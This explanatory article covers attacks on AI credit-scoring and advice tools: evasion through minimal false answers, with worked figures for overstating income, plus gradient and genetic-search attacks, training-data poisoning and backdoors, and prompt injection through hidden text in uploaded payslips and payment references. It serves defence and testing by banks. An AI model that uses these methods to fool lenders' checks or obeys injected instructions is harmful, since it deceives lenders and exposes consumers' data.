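Article 15 of the AI Act lists evasion among the attacks that a high-risk system must withstand. An applicant can attempt it without technical skill by entering a false answer and seeing whether the recommendation changes. In the running example, a fairly small lie lowers the consumer's estimated default risk from 13.4 percent to below the 10 percent limit for a recommendation.

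### The smallest false answer that works

Researchers treat evasion as a minimisation problem: of all the records an applicant could submit, find the one closest to the truth that still gets the favourable answer. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, studied a Luxembourg bank's scoring system in 2020 and added the conditions that financial records need. In simplified form, with x₀ as the true record and x as the altered one, the problem is:

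minimise the distance between x and x₀, so that

- the model's decision on x is the one the attacker wants,
- x obeys every rule for a valid record, and
- x equals x₀ in every field the attacker cannot alter.

The distance between an applicant's true and altered answers is a stand-in for the effort and risk of discovery that matter to her. It can be a poor one, because a large lie about the purpose of the loan may be easier and less risky than a small lie about her salary.

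In the example model, her z is −1.87 and has to fall by 0.327 to reach the limit. Every extra thousand euros of monthly income lowers z by 0.8, so she would have to overstate her monthly income by 0.327 / 0.8 thousand euros, or about 409 euros. She could instead understate her debt ratio by 0.327 / 3.0, or about 0.11.

That calculation changes one input and holds the other fixed. But if the tool works out the debt ratio itself, a false income helps her twice, because a higher income also lowers the ratio. Overstating her income by about 275 euros is then enough. If she claims 2,675 euros and truthfully enters repayments of 840, the ratio drops from 0.35 to 0.314 and z falls just below the limit. She can also falsify both answers, by leaving out the 120-euro instalment on her zero-interest purchase and adding about 155 euros to her income.

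| What the bank verifies | What she still has to falsify |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 275 euros of income, or two smaller amounts |
| Debts only | About 275 euros of income |
| Income only | About 262 of her 840 euros in monthly repayments |
| Income and debts | No false answer works |

If the bank checks only her debts, the combined lie no longer works, but she can lie about her income as easily as before. If it checks only her income, she has to hide almost a third of her repayments, and the account transactions that confirm her salary may well show those repayments too. For this model, a bank that can make only one check should check income.

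An applicant can work out the income a tool requires without knowing any of its weights, even if it answers only "recommended" or "not recommended". She tries an income of 2,800 euros and gets a recommendation, then tries 2,600, 2,700, 2,650 and 2,675. After these five attempts she knows the required figure to within 25 euros. Banks can look for this pattern, though honest consumers also try out different figures. Varying the loan amount or the term is an intended use of the tool, but entering five different salaries in ten minutes probably isn't.

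### Why attacks on images produce impossible loans

Most evasion algorithms come from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Loan records allow far fewer changes. The applicant cannot edit the credit history that a database holds about her. The loan's purpose must be a single category, such as a car or a kitchen, rather than a mix of the two. Related figures must also agree. If an algorithm cuts the example loan from 5,000 to 4,800 euros, it must also lower the monthly instalment over 24 months from 226 to 217 euros.

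Ghamizi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried three existing attacks on the Luxembourg system. Two changed the model's decision in 75 and 80 percent of cases and the third in 17 percent, but none of the altered records satisfied the bank's rules. In SnT's *Securing Bank Industry AI Against Adversaries*, Maxime Cordy, who led the project, says that methods from computer vision "just don't translate well into this alpha-numeric domain".

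Closeness to the original also has a different meaning for tabular data. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on this kind of data by how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are, for example how far the values move and how many fields change. The number of fields matters to an applicant because one false answer is easier to keep consistent than eight.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

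A gradient shows how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example model, the gradient of z is the two weights, −0.8 for income and 3.0 for the debt ratio, so an attacker who has them knows to raise income and lower the ratio. The three attacks below all use the gradient but differ in how far they move the inputs. They normally work on inputs the lender has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose incomes in the data range from 0 to 10,000 euros and debt ratios from 0 to 1, and the attack moves the two inputs separately.

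The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step. It uses only the direction of each gradient, not its size, and changes every alterable input by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, it adds 1,000 euros to the consumer's income and subtracts 0.1 from her debt ratio. Her estimated risk falls to 4.9 percent, far lower than she needs.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Whenever a value moves outside the permitted range, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. Recalculating helps against a neural network, whose gradient changes from one input to another. In a logistic regression the gradient's direction never changes, so PGD ends up where FGSM does.

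DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the decision changes. It treats the boundary as a straight line, steps just across it, and repeats the procedure if the boundary is curved. For the example consumer, it raises income by about 358 euros and lowers the debt ratio by 0.013. It measures distance in rescaled units and doesn't account for which figure is easier to falsify, as a real applicant would.

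Researchers have since adapted these methods to tables. To keep a field fixed, they usually set its gradient to zero so that the attack doesn't change it. When one figure depends on another, the attack can recalculate it after every step, so that the instalment changes with the loan amount. The same kind of repair turns a mixture of categories back into a single one.

### Attacks that search

Gradients don't help against decision trees, which many lenders use in large groups called random forests or boosted trees. Each split in a tree depends on a condition, such as whether income exceeds 2,500 euros. Raising an income from 2,410 to 2,420 doesn't change which conditions are met, so the gradient is zero until the value crosses a threshold and the output jumps.

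The bank that Ghamizi and colleagues studied, BGL BNP Paribas, used a forest of 500 trees to approve overdrafts. Customers did not fill in a form there. The threat was an outsider who could alter requests and customer profiles. The researchers assumed that such a person could change 16 of the 46 fields, and built a genetic algorithm that works by trial and selection:

1. Take an overdraft request that the system correctly refused, and create 40 variants by changing the alterable fields at random.
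2. Score each variant on how likely the model is to refuse it, how far it is from the original, how large the overdraft is, and how badly it breaks the rules for valid records. Breaking the rules carries by far the largest penalty.
3. Compare the variants in pairs and discard the worse of each pair.
4. Combine the survivors' values into new variants, change a few values at random, and return to step 2.

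The algorithm repeats this for 10,000 rounds. It needs the model's output probabilities and input format, but no information about the trees themselves. It found valid and worthwhile frauds for 8.45 percent of 4,000 refused requests, producing more than 13,000 altered records in total. The search took 24 days on the bank's server, or roughly nine minutes per request, which is slow for a laboratory test but fast enough for a fraudster.

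An intermediate result explains why the earlier attacks had failed. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the original request, the search still fooled the model but no longer found any valid records. The original request is real and satisfies all the rules, and valid alternatives tend to lie close to it.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) first runs a fast gradient attack that respects the rules of the data, then a slower genetic search. It proposes this combination as the minimum test for any tabular model presented as robust.

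### How current models perform

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used this combined attack on loan data from the US lender Lending Club. It focuses mainly on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two foundation models for tables. Developers train such a model once, on huge numbers of artificial tables. A bank then gives it up to 10,000 of its own past loans as examples, and the model scores new applicants without further training. This would appeal to a small bank with no data science team.

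The table gives the percentage of risky loans that each model recognised.

| Model | Type | Without an attack | Under the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Neural network | 66.0 | 52.6 |
| Random forest | Trees | 64.6 | 27.5 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 67.9 | 10.3 |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 59.6 | 10.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 59.7 | 9.0 |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 70.2 | 5.6 |
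| RLN | Neural network | 68.1 | 0.0 |

The five conventional models are within six points of each other without an attack, but range from 0 to 53 percent under attack. A bank that compares models only on ordinary data would miss this difference. The type of model does not reliably predict how it performs under attack either, since neural networks ranked both first and last.

Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and a generous allowance of changes, which they describe as the most favourable case for the attacker. An applicant at home has neither. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection, however. Altered records calculated on VIME, another neural network, cut XGBoost's detection rate to 10.2 percent, about as low as a direct attack on XGBoost did. An attacker with similar loan data could therefore build a substitute model, practise on it and use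 the results against another model. This doesn't always work, since records calculated on STG left XGBoost's detection rate at 58.5 percent.

### Retraining the model on attacked records

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. The developer alters records to fool the model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the model so that it learns to recognise a risky borrower despite false answers. But the developer has to choose which attacks to train on.

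Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente, tested how far the protection extends, using almost 400,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained six versions of each, one on clean data and five on a mixture of 80 percent clean and 20 percent attacked records. Four of the mixtures used a single attack each, and the fifth combined all four. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise resembles careless data entry more than deliberate lying, because it pushes some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps categories without using the model.

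The attacks could change only answers that an applicant might plausibly misstate, but they still caused the model to miss more defaulters. The transformer trained on clean data detected 76 percent of defaulters without an attack, 66 percent under FGSM and 51 percent under DeepFool. These figures are approximate, since another set of runs in the appendix gives 60 percent for DeepFool.

The next table shows the percentage of defaulters that the transformer caught after each kind of training. The table leaves out PGD because its results were almost the same as FGSM's.

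| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 76 | 66 | 51 | 74 |
| FGSM | 68 | 94 | 65 | 66 |
| DeepFool | 72 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 73 | 63 | 47 | 70 |
| Mixture of all four | 75 | 95 | 76 | 73 |

Training on one attack protects mainly against that attack and similar ones. FGSM training did not protect against salt-and-pepper noise, and training on the noise left the model slightly more vulnerable to FGSM and DeepFool. Training on the mixture worked best overall, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it to lenders who don't know what kind of attack to expect. When they repeated the experiment with loans from another US platform, Prosper, training on gradient attacks again gave little protection against noise, but the mixture no longer matched the best single-attack training.

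Niewzwaag and colleagues report that retraining reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly and sometimes improved it. For the transformer trained on FGSM, overall accuracy without an attack rose from 82 to 85 percent, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 76 to 68 percent. The model classified more borrowers as likely to repay, which raises overall accuracy when most borrowers do. Its ability to rank borrowers by risk hardly changed, so a stricter cut-off would probably recover most of the loss.

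Retraining can also make a model much worse. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, it raised TabTransformer's detection rate under the combined attack from 5.6 to 69.9 percent. But STG, the most robust model before retraining, afterwards detected only 17 percent of risky loans even without an attack.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

The 94 percent detection rate in the Twente results is somewhat suspect. The transformer trained on FGSM caught 94 percent of the defaulters who used FGSM and 68 percent of those who told the truth, so lying made a defaulter more likely to be caught. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the alterable fields by a fixed amount and that the retrained model learns to recognise the shift.

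An attacker who had studied the retrained model would not submit such a record. The clearest evidence is the logistic regression, which after FGSM training caught 87 percent of defaulters under FGSM and 71 percent without an attack. In a linear model, an FGSM step calculated from the model's own weights always lowers the estimated risk, so it cannot increase the number of defaulters caught. The altered records were almost certainly calculated using a different model, most likely the one trained on clean data. If so, the high figures measure resistance to an attacker who studied the old model and did not know that the bank had replaced it.

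A bank has to assume that applicants and brokers will learn which answers get a better result, because a defence that relies on their ignorance fails once they do. The bank can replace its model overnight, but a refused applicant can try again the next morning, and a broker with many clients will soon notice that an old trick has stopped working.

Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2 by replacing some of its example loans with versions altered by a fast gradient attack. This raised the share of risky loans it recognised under that attack from 22 to 42 percent. Under the stronger combined attack, which adds the genetic search, it recognised only 14.7 percent, so a bank that tested only the gradient attack would have reported that the hardening worked.

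Input checks also need to be tested against attackers who know about them. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club data and compared two ways of dealing with impossible records, using the same model and the same limit on the size of the changes. When an ordinary attack was run and the invalid results were thrown out, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the validity rules and fixed fields were built into the attack, 2,832 succeeded, in a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. The first result shows only that an attacker who knows nothing about a plausibility check rarely gets past it, not that the check stops almost every attack.

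Zeng and colleagues also tried a simple defence that cuts extreme values back to three standard deviations from the average. It gave no protection on the loan data. An income of 2,675 euros is not extreme, and applicants who change their answers as little as possible will rarely report unusual values. Adversarial training helped much more in the same test. The network trained this way ranked borrowers about as well under attack as the undefended network did without an attack.

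Ghamizi and colleagues ran their search again after retraining the bank's model, using 4,000 new requests, and found no valid fraud. Because the search worked with the new model's outputs, this is better evidence than a replay of old records. But they used the same search with the same settings and tried no other attack on the retrained model. Their conclusion that the system had become immune to their attack is fair, but it doesn't extend to other attacks.

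When a bank runs its own tests, it should therefore recalculate every attack against the finished tool, with all the tool's input checks written into the attack as constraints. At least one attack should be of a kind the developers did not use in training.

### Proofs that no small change will work

A failed attack shows only that one method found nothing. For some models, it is possible to prove that nothing exists to be found.

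In the example model, simple arithmetic shows how much false answers can change the result. Suppose the bank's checks ensure that a stated income is at most 100 euros too high and a debt ratio at most 0.03 too low. An applicant can then lower z by at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 3.0 × 0.03 = 0.17. The consumer needs to lower it by 0.327, so no false answers within those limits get her a recommendation, whatever algorithm she uses. The same holds for every applicant whose estimate based on true answers is above about 11.6 percent. Applicants between 10 and 11.6 percent might still get a recommendation by giving false answers, and the bank can decide whether that is acceptable.

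Boosted trees take more work to test. For each tree, the tester finds all the end points that an applicant could reach by changing her answers within the limits, and takes the most favourable one. Adding up the values of these end points gives a score that she cannot beat within those limits. If that score still leads to a refusal, no permitted change to her answers would get her approved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the best end point in one tree may require an income of 2,450 euros and the best in another an income of 2,550, and she can't report both.

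An exact answer requires the tester to consider all the trees together, which can take far too long. Ghamizi and colleagues tried an older method of this kind on a smaller credit dataset with simple rules, and it had produced no valid attacks after 20 hours. Developers can instead make the proof easier by building the limits into training. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein published a way to train boosted trees that are provably robust.

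The proof covers only changes of up to 100 euros, because someone decided that the bank's checks would catch anything larger. It also covers only the scoring model, not a chatbot that misreads the consumer's answer before the model receives it.

### Cheating, gaming and real improvement

The input changes discussed so far have all been lies, but applicants also respond honestly to a scoring rule. A tool that treated every such change as an attack would penalize people for following its advice.

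The example consumer could pay off her zero-interest purchase from her savings instead of leaving it out of her answers. The model gives 11.7 percent either way, but paying it off probably makes her a somewhat safer borrower, although it reduces her savings. An intermediate case would be having her brother send her 300 euros a month, which she gives back in cash, so that her account shows a higher income. The transactions are real but don't make her more likely to repay.

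Economists and computer scientists study such responses under the name strategic classification. The lender chooses a rule, applicants see it or work it out, and each changes her behaviour as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. A sensible lender anticipates this when choosing the rule. In the version that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use, the rule is linear and the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. Someone whose natural behaviour is x then shows

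x* = x + C⁻¹β

where β holds the weights in the rule and C the costs of manipulation. With a single input, this means that doubling the weight doubles the distortion, and doubling the cost halves it. The lender should therefore put less weight on inputs that are cheap to fake, even if they were the best predictors in the old data. Ordinary training does the opposite, because it uses data from a time when nobody had a reason to fake them.

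Björkegren and colleagues tested the idea in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans based on how people use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use. First they randomly assigned people rewards for particular behaviours, such as making more calls, to measure how easily each could be changed. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. They then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to anyone the app classified as, for instance, a high earner.

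Rules that accounted for manipulation classified people more accurately than standard ones, especially when participants knew how the rule worked. Disclosing the rules reduced the performance of the standard ones by 23 percent and of those that accounted for manipulation by about 9 percent. The experiment suggests that a lender can explain its refusals much more fully if its model accounts for how applicants may respond to the explanation. But the participants were earning small rewards, not borrowing money, and they changed how they used their phones instead of giving false answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different for loan applications.

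Anticipating manipulation can also hurt honest applicants. Suppose the bank assumed that everyone lowered their z by 0.327, as the example consumer could. To keep out people with a true risk above 10 percent, it would have to lower its limit to about 7.4 percent. An honest applicant with a 9 percent risk would then lose her recommendation because other applicants lie.

Robustness also conflicts with the right to improve. If a model's output never changes with income, it is perfectly robust to false incomes, but a pay rise doesn't help the applicant either. *CERBO* (2026), which starts from the rejected applicant's position, lets the operator of a boosted-tree model set in advance what share of rejected people should have a realistic way to gain approval, then certifies the actions that would achieve it. The mathematics is close to that of robustness, but a robustness proof shows that no small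 change alters the decision, while this proof shows that some feasible change does. A bank can want both if it separates verified changes from unverified ones. The recommendation should not change because of an unverified claim of 275 extra euros, but it should respond to a payslip that shows them.

### Do document checks make these attacks unimportant?

Many bankers would say that this research overlooks how banks check applications. Banks ask for payslips, read account transactions and query credit databases. An applicant who cannot change the inputs that matter cannot use an attack such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on them.

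The objection is right about verified fields, and some research supports it. On a dataset of online card payments, Zeng and colleagues found 94 successful attacks when the attacker could alter any field, but only 4 when the fields outside the attacker's control were locked. The locked fields contained most of the information the model relied on. The attacks in the Twente study also assume that nobody checks income or debts. A bank that checks both will not see the study's worst-case drop from 76 to 51 percent.

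On the Lending Club data, however, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions whether or not fields were locked. Locking only ensured that all the altered records were valid. The attack could succeed by changing just the fields that stayed open, including income, loan amount, purpose and term. Whether verification works therefore depends on which fields a bank verifies and how heavily its model relies on the rest. In the Luxembourg system, the attacker could not change 30 of the 46 fields, but the search still succeeded for one request in twelve.

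The objection is weaker still because a false answer can produce a false recommendation before a credit check exposes it. The legal duty to verify covers lending but not advice, so a standalone tool may ask for no documents. An applicant who lied has mostly wasted her own time, but if a broker entered the false answer for her, she may believe that an impartial tool found the loan suitable.

None of these studies shows how often real applicants manipulate a scoring model in this way. The attacks are simplified, as Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary lying about income is surely more common than gradient-based attacks. A bank can still use the attacks to decide which fields to verify first, by running them with each field locked in turn and seeing which lock prevents the most wrong recommendations. If it verifies those fields before the tool gives its advice, the remaining attacks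 are a minor problem. If it waits until the loan application, it has to assume that anyone willing to overstate her salary by 275 euros can get the recommendation she wants.

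## Corrupted training data and hidden instructions

A bank that verifies every applicant's income and debts can still give bad advice if someone has poisoned its training data or has hidden instructions in the text its language model processes.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 subtypes and groups them by the stage at which they take effect.

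| Stage | Attacks | Example in a credit advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning (3 subtypes), model poisoning (3) | An employee relabels old loans, or a partner corrupts a jointly trained model |
| Deployment and inference | Manipulated inputs (4) | An applicant overstates her income |
| Operation and monitoring | Prompt injection (4), deepfakes (3) | A document contains instructions, or a fake face passes a video identity check |

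The researchers rate the risk highest for forged training records, backdoors, instructions hidden in outside documents, and face-swapped video. These ratings are their judgement and don't measure how often lenders suffer such attacks.

### How false records shift a scoring model

The simplest poisoning attack changes only some of the labels that mark past loans as repaid or defaulted. Suppose a bank has 50,000 past loans, of which 2,500 defaulted, and an employee relabels a random quarter of the defaults as repaid. This changes about 625 labels, or 1.25 percent of the records. When the bank retrains its model, the new model underestimates everyone's default risk by roughly a quarter. The example consumer's estimate drops from 13.4 percent to about 10 percent, the limit for a recommendation.

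The bank would eventually notice such a crude attack, because about a third more borrowers would default than the model predicted. But defaults take months or years to appear, and the bank would be lending on false estimates in the meantime.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) corrupted the training data of linear regression models, including models trained on loan assessment data, and developed a fast attack that needs only limited knowledge of the training process. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on insurance claims in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the labels at random. The share of frauds the model detected fell from 88 to 47 percent. The effect was probably this large because fraud is rare, so a small share of all labels can be a large share of the fraud labels. Defaults are rare too. If someone at the example bank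 swapped labels between defaulted and repaid loans until 5 percent of all labels were wrong, half of the defaults would carry the wrong label.

An attacker who wants one particular decision needs far fewer records. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the most direct method, copying the target's record exactly, giving the copy the wrong outcome and putting it among the past records. The test covered five models and 30 public datasets, each with at most 2,400 past records. Two of the models were newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL, the foundation models that read past records as examples each time they make a prediction. The other three were conventional models, which Alparslan retrained on the forged data.

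On average, one forged record reversed 98.7 percent of the random forest's correct predictions, 65 percent of TabPFN's and 53 percent of TabICL's. The figure was 52 percent for CatBoost, a type of boosted trees, and only 1.8 percent for logistic regression. One of the 30 datasets was about credit, and the table shows the percentage of correct predictions on it that the forged records reversed. The second column gives the chance that the model, without an attack, correctly ranks a pair of records, one from each class.

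| Model | Correct ranking, no attack | 1 forged record | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CatBoost | 84 | 20 | 62 | 85 | 97 |
| TabPFN | 85 | 15 | 39 | 73 | 100 |
| TabICL | 84 | 3 | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | 77 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Alparslan attacked only about 40 credit records per model, so 3 percent is a single record. But the differences between the models are large, and the way they work explains why. The random forest grew each tree until every end point contained only one outcome. A given record is in the random sample behind about 63 percent of the trees, and in those trees the target lands on the same end point as its forged copy. Most trees therefore vote for the wrong outcome. A logistic regression fits a few weights to all the records at once, and one record among 2,400 barely changes them. But the logistic regression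 was also the worst at ranking borrowers, so a bank that chooses it for its resistance to this attack gives up some accuracy.

TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of past records. In cases where one forged copy reversed the prediction, the copy received 31 percent of the weight on average, which is not enough to decide the vote alone. But it also raised the share of weight given to genuine records with the wrong outcome from 11 to 45 percent.

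Checks of overall accuracy do not reveal this attack because the models' performance on everyone else hardly changed. When Alparslan added copies with the correct outcome instead, almost no predictions flipped, so the false label caused the flips.

The attacker needs write access to the loan records, which an employee who enters loan outcomes has but an applicant does not. To affect a conventional model, the forged record must be in place before the bank retrains it. If a foundation model reads directly from a live loan table, the record takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

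The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, and input data as data on which the system bases an output. The past loans in such a table, which a foundation model reads, have features of both, and Alparslan leaves the classification to lawyers. The classification matters to a local bank that uses its own loan records with a supplier's model, because the deployer's duties for input data apply if those records are input data.

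### Backdoors that tie a pattern to approval

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that affects only applicants who know about it. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a combination of loan purpose, term and amount that rarely occurs together.
2. The attacker writes the trigger into a small share of the training records and labels those loans as repaid.
3. The bank trains its model, which learns that the combination signals a safe borrower.
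4. An applicant who enters the combination gets a low risk estimate, while the model treats everyone else normally.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested backdoor attacks on several datasets, including one of 589,000 loans. Their attacker could alter training records but knew nothing about the model. The most conspicuous triggers used values outside the normal range. A less conspicuous one set three important fields to their most common values, a combination found in no genuine record. In most cases, altering up to 3 percent of the records made the trigger work almost every time. When the trigger was the lowest value of each field, 0.4 percent was usually enough. Accuracy on ordinary records, which was 66 or 67 percent for the loans, hardly changed.

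For a bank with 50,000 past loans, these shares amount to 1,500 and 200 records. A data supplier or an employee with database access could alter that many, but a single applicant could not.

The attacker can also calculate a trigger instead of picking common values. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) trained their own model and searched for a small change that pushed the model's answer towards the one they wanted. They applied this change to 1 percent of the training records. In most cases the trigger succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. It also worked on the boosted-tree model XGBoost, although they calculated it on a neural network. On US census data, XGBoost gave the attacker's answer for about 99 percent of the records with the trigger, while its accuracy on other records stayed at about 85 percent.

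None of the five datasets in that study contained loan applications, and an attack's success depends heavily on the data. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated the common-values attack on the census data with 2 percent of the records altered, it succeeded in only 2 to 19 percent of cases. A bank that tries one published backdoor on its own model and sees it fail still knows little about whether others would work.

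Backdoors can also enter through joint training. In one arrangement, a bank holds repayment histories, a partner holds other facts about the same people, and the two train a model together without exchanging data. Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked such a model from the partner's side, using Lending Club loans. The partner never saw which loans had defaulted, but inferred this from the size of the corrections the training process sent back. According to Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, the trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time, and the model ranked ordinary borrowers as well as before.

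The running example's scoring model cannot contain a backdoor, because two weights cannot single out a rare combination. A realistic logistic regression is more vulnerable because it can give every loan purpose its own weight. If few genuine customers borrow for boat repairs, a modest number of forged loans determines that weight, and a value of −0.33 would be enough to get the example consumer a recommendation. But anyone who reads the list of weights can see this value and question why boat repair loans appear so safe. A backdoor is harder to spot in a forest of 500 trees, which has no such list.

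### Retraining on the tool's own customers

Lenders retrain their models to keep up with drift, and people who used the tool may supply some of the new training data.

A customer chooses the answers on her application, but her label in the training data depends on whether she repays. This is weaker protection than it seems, because a broker could corrupt the data using only true labels. The broker could put the same unusual combination of purpose and term into the applications of reliable clients, wait until they have repaid, and use the combination for risky clients once the bank has retrained its model. Pleiter and colleagues tested a similar attack, altering only records that already had the desired outcome. On the loan data it worked about as well as using false labels, but they had to alter about twice the share of records. They used a value outside the normal range, which an application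 form would probably reject, so the attack would be harder for a broker.

The attacker also needs many loans. One percent of 50,000 loans is 500, more than most brokers will place with one bank, though at a small lender with 5,000 past loans it is only 50. The attack becomes much easier if the tool also learns from whether users accepted a recommendation or rated it as helpful, because a false rating takes only a few clicks, while a repayment record takes months and money.

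Attackers can also spread the false records over many model updates. In an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024), which Zeng, Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker added a few malicious records in each update. The model misclassified 0.21 percent of cases after five updates, 0.73 percent after ten and 30 percent after fifteen. The data were artificial and had only two dimensions, so a real credit model may behave differently. But a bank that compared each version only with the previous one could have approved ten poisoned updates in a row.

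### What checks on training data catch and miss

Provenance checks establish where each record came from and who has changed it. A bank can compare the labels with its payment ledger, since a loan marked as repaid should have matching payments. This would expose the employee who relabels defaults and a forged copy with no loan account, but not the broker, whose loans are all genuine. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the data, including the software that assembles them, and logging the records used to produce each prediction. Investigators could then find a forged record even after the attacker had deleted it.

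Outlier screening looks for records that don't resemble the rest, so it catches values outside the normal range but not a trigger made of common values. A more advanced method, spectral signatures, examines how a neural network responds internally to each training record and flags the records that stand out. It was the most effective defence that Pleiter and colleagues tested, but it mostly failed to separate poisoned from clean records when they built the trigger from values common among records with the desired outcome. CatBack evaded spectral signatures in more than 78 percent of cases. The method also needs the training data, so a bank that buys a finished model has to rely on its supplier to run it.

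A tool can use a simple defence against Alparslan's attack: before each prediction, it checks whether the past records include an exact copy of the applicant's. This check found every forged record in the experiment. It also raised false alarms for 2 percent of ordinary cases across the 30 datasets, but for practically none in the credit data. An attacker can evade the check by changing the copied income by one euro, though Alparslan did not test how well such near copies work.

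A retraining gate is a set of tests that a new model must pass before it replaces the old one. Most gates compare accuracy, which backdoors are designed to leave unchanged. A better gate also compares individual recommendations. If the new model approves 200 people whom the old one refused, and 150 of them borrowed for the same unusual purpose, the bank should find out why. To detect gradual poisoning, the bank needs to compare the new model with both the last version and a trusted version from many retraining rounds ago. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor if no test record contains the trigger.

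The bank can search the finished model directly for triggers that use only a few inputs. With 28 inputs, there are 3,276 ways to choose three, and if each input has 20 possible values or ranges, that makes about 26 million combinations. A computer can try them all on a few clearly risky profiles and list those that produce a recommendation. A person has to review the list because it will also include legitimate combinations, such as a high income with low debts. The search becomes impractical for triggers that cover many fields or depend on exact amounts.

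A model can also be repaired after training. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a neural network that are least active on clean data, then retrains the rest on clean records. On forest survey data, Pleiter and colleagues used it to reduce a backdoor's success rate from 99.7 to 4.2 percent, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Against CatBack, fine-pruning failed in more than three quarters of the tests.

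### How a document can act as an instruction

If the tool uses a language model to communicate with consumers, instructions hidden in uploaded documents are another weakness. When a consumer uploads a payslip, the tool converts it to text and gives it to the model in one sequence with the bank's instructions and the conversation so far. Developers train models to give the bank's instructions priority, but nothing in the sequence enforces that priority. A sentence in the payslip phrased as a command can therefore affect the model as if the bank had written it. People may not see the sentence, for instance if it is in white letters on a white background.

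The consumer can type instructions to the tool into the chat or add them to her own payslip, but she may also be the victim of instructions written by others. Her bank statement contains payment references written by other people, so anyone who sends her one cent can include text that the tool will later read. A lender on a comparison platform can do the same in its loan descriptions.

A successful injection could change three things:

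- **The facts recorded.** If the model records the example consumer's debt repayments as 480 euros instead of 840, her estimated default risk falls from 13.4 to 8.9 percent and the tool recommends the loan.
- **The product recommended.** If the language model itself chooses among the loans, text in one product description can tilt the choice. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed a method that calculates text for this purpose, to make a language model acting as a judge prefer a particular answer.
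- **The disclosure of another customer's data.** This requires the model to have access to such data, for example through a search function that covers all customers. Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) got AI agents to leak personal data that they had come across while carrying out banking tasks.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues describe these experiments and several others that show how hard it is to filter such text. Hackett and colleagues (2025) disguised instructions with unusual character encodings. One technique got past the detection tools every time on two datasets, and the language model could still read the text. Another group adapted its injections to known defences and defeated them. A third attacked commercial agents without knowing how they worked and succeeded about 72 percent of the time on average. None of these experiments used a credit advice tool, so the success rate against a bank's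 chatbot could be much higher or lower.

### When different wording changes the advice

Advice from a language model can also change when nobody is attacking it. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584 asked to borrow $3,064 for legal expenses. When the application was in flawless English, the model approved it and called the low debts and stable profession compelling. When the application had the same financial details but frequent grammatical errors, the model rejected it, saying the credit score was too low. The quoted reasoning does not mention grammar in either case, so a bank that read only the model's explanations would not notice the problem.

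One pair of applications shows that wording can reverse a decision, but not how often it does. In a credit advice tool, the effect would fall mainly on people who write in a second language or have had little schooling. Other irrelevant details can also matter. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mortgage applications and found systematic biases, linked to non-English names, in which applicants the models perceived as foreign.

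Several studies have designs that a bank can adapt to measure such effects:

- *Accept or Deny?* (2025) turns the same table of applicant data into text in different ways and asks the same yes-or-no question about repayment in several wordings.
- *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses pairs of mortgage applications that differ only in the income level and minority share of the neighbourhood. The model has to choose its reasons for a refusal from nine standard codes, which makes them easy to compare.
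- *AgentFairBench* (2026) keeps the loan application fixed and varies the developer's instruction. In one version the model decides directly, in another it reasons step by step, and in a third it simulates a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. A control instruction is almost exactly as long as the step-by-step one but doesn't ask for reasoning, which separates the effect of reasoning from that of a longer prompt.

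A bank's own test also needs a control, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. Suppose the bank enters 200 consumer profiles twice in the same words, and 6 recommendations change. If 30 change when it enters the profiles in two different wordings, only about 24 of those changes are due to the wording. The bank should include emotional or insistent versions, such as one in which the consumer writes that she has already chosen the car. Consumer Reports lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a separate criterion for judging financial AI.

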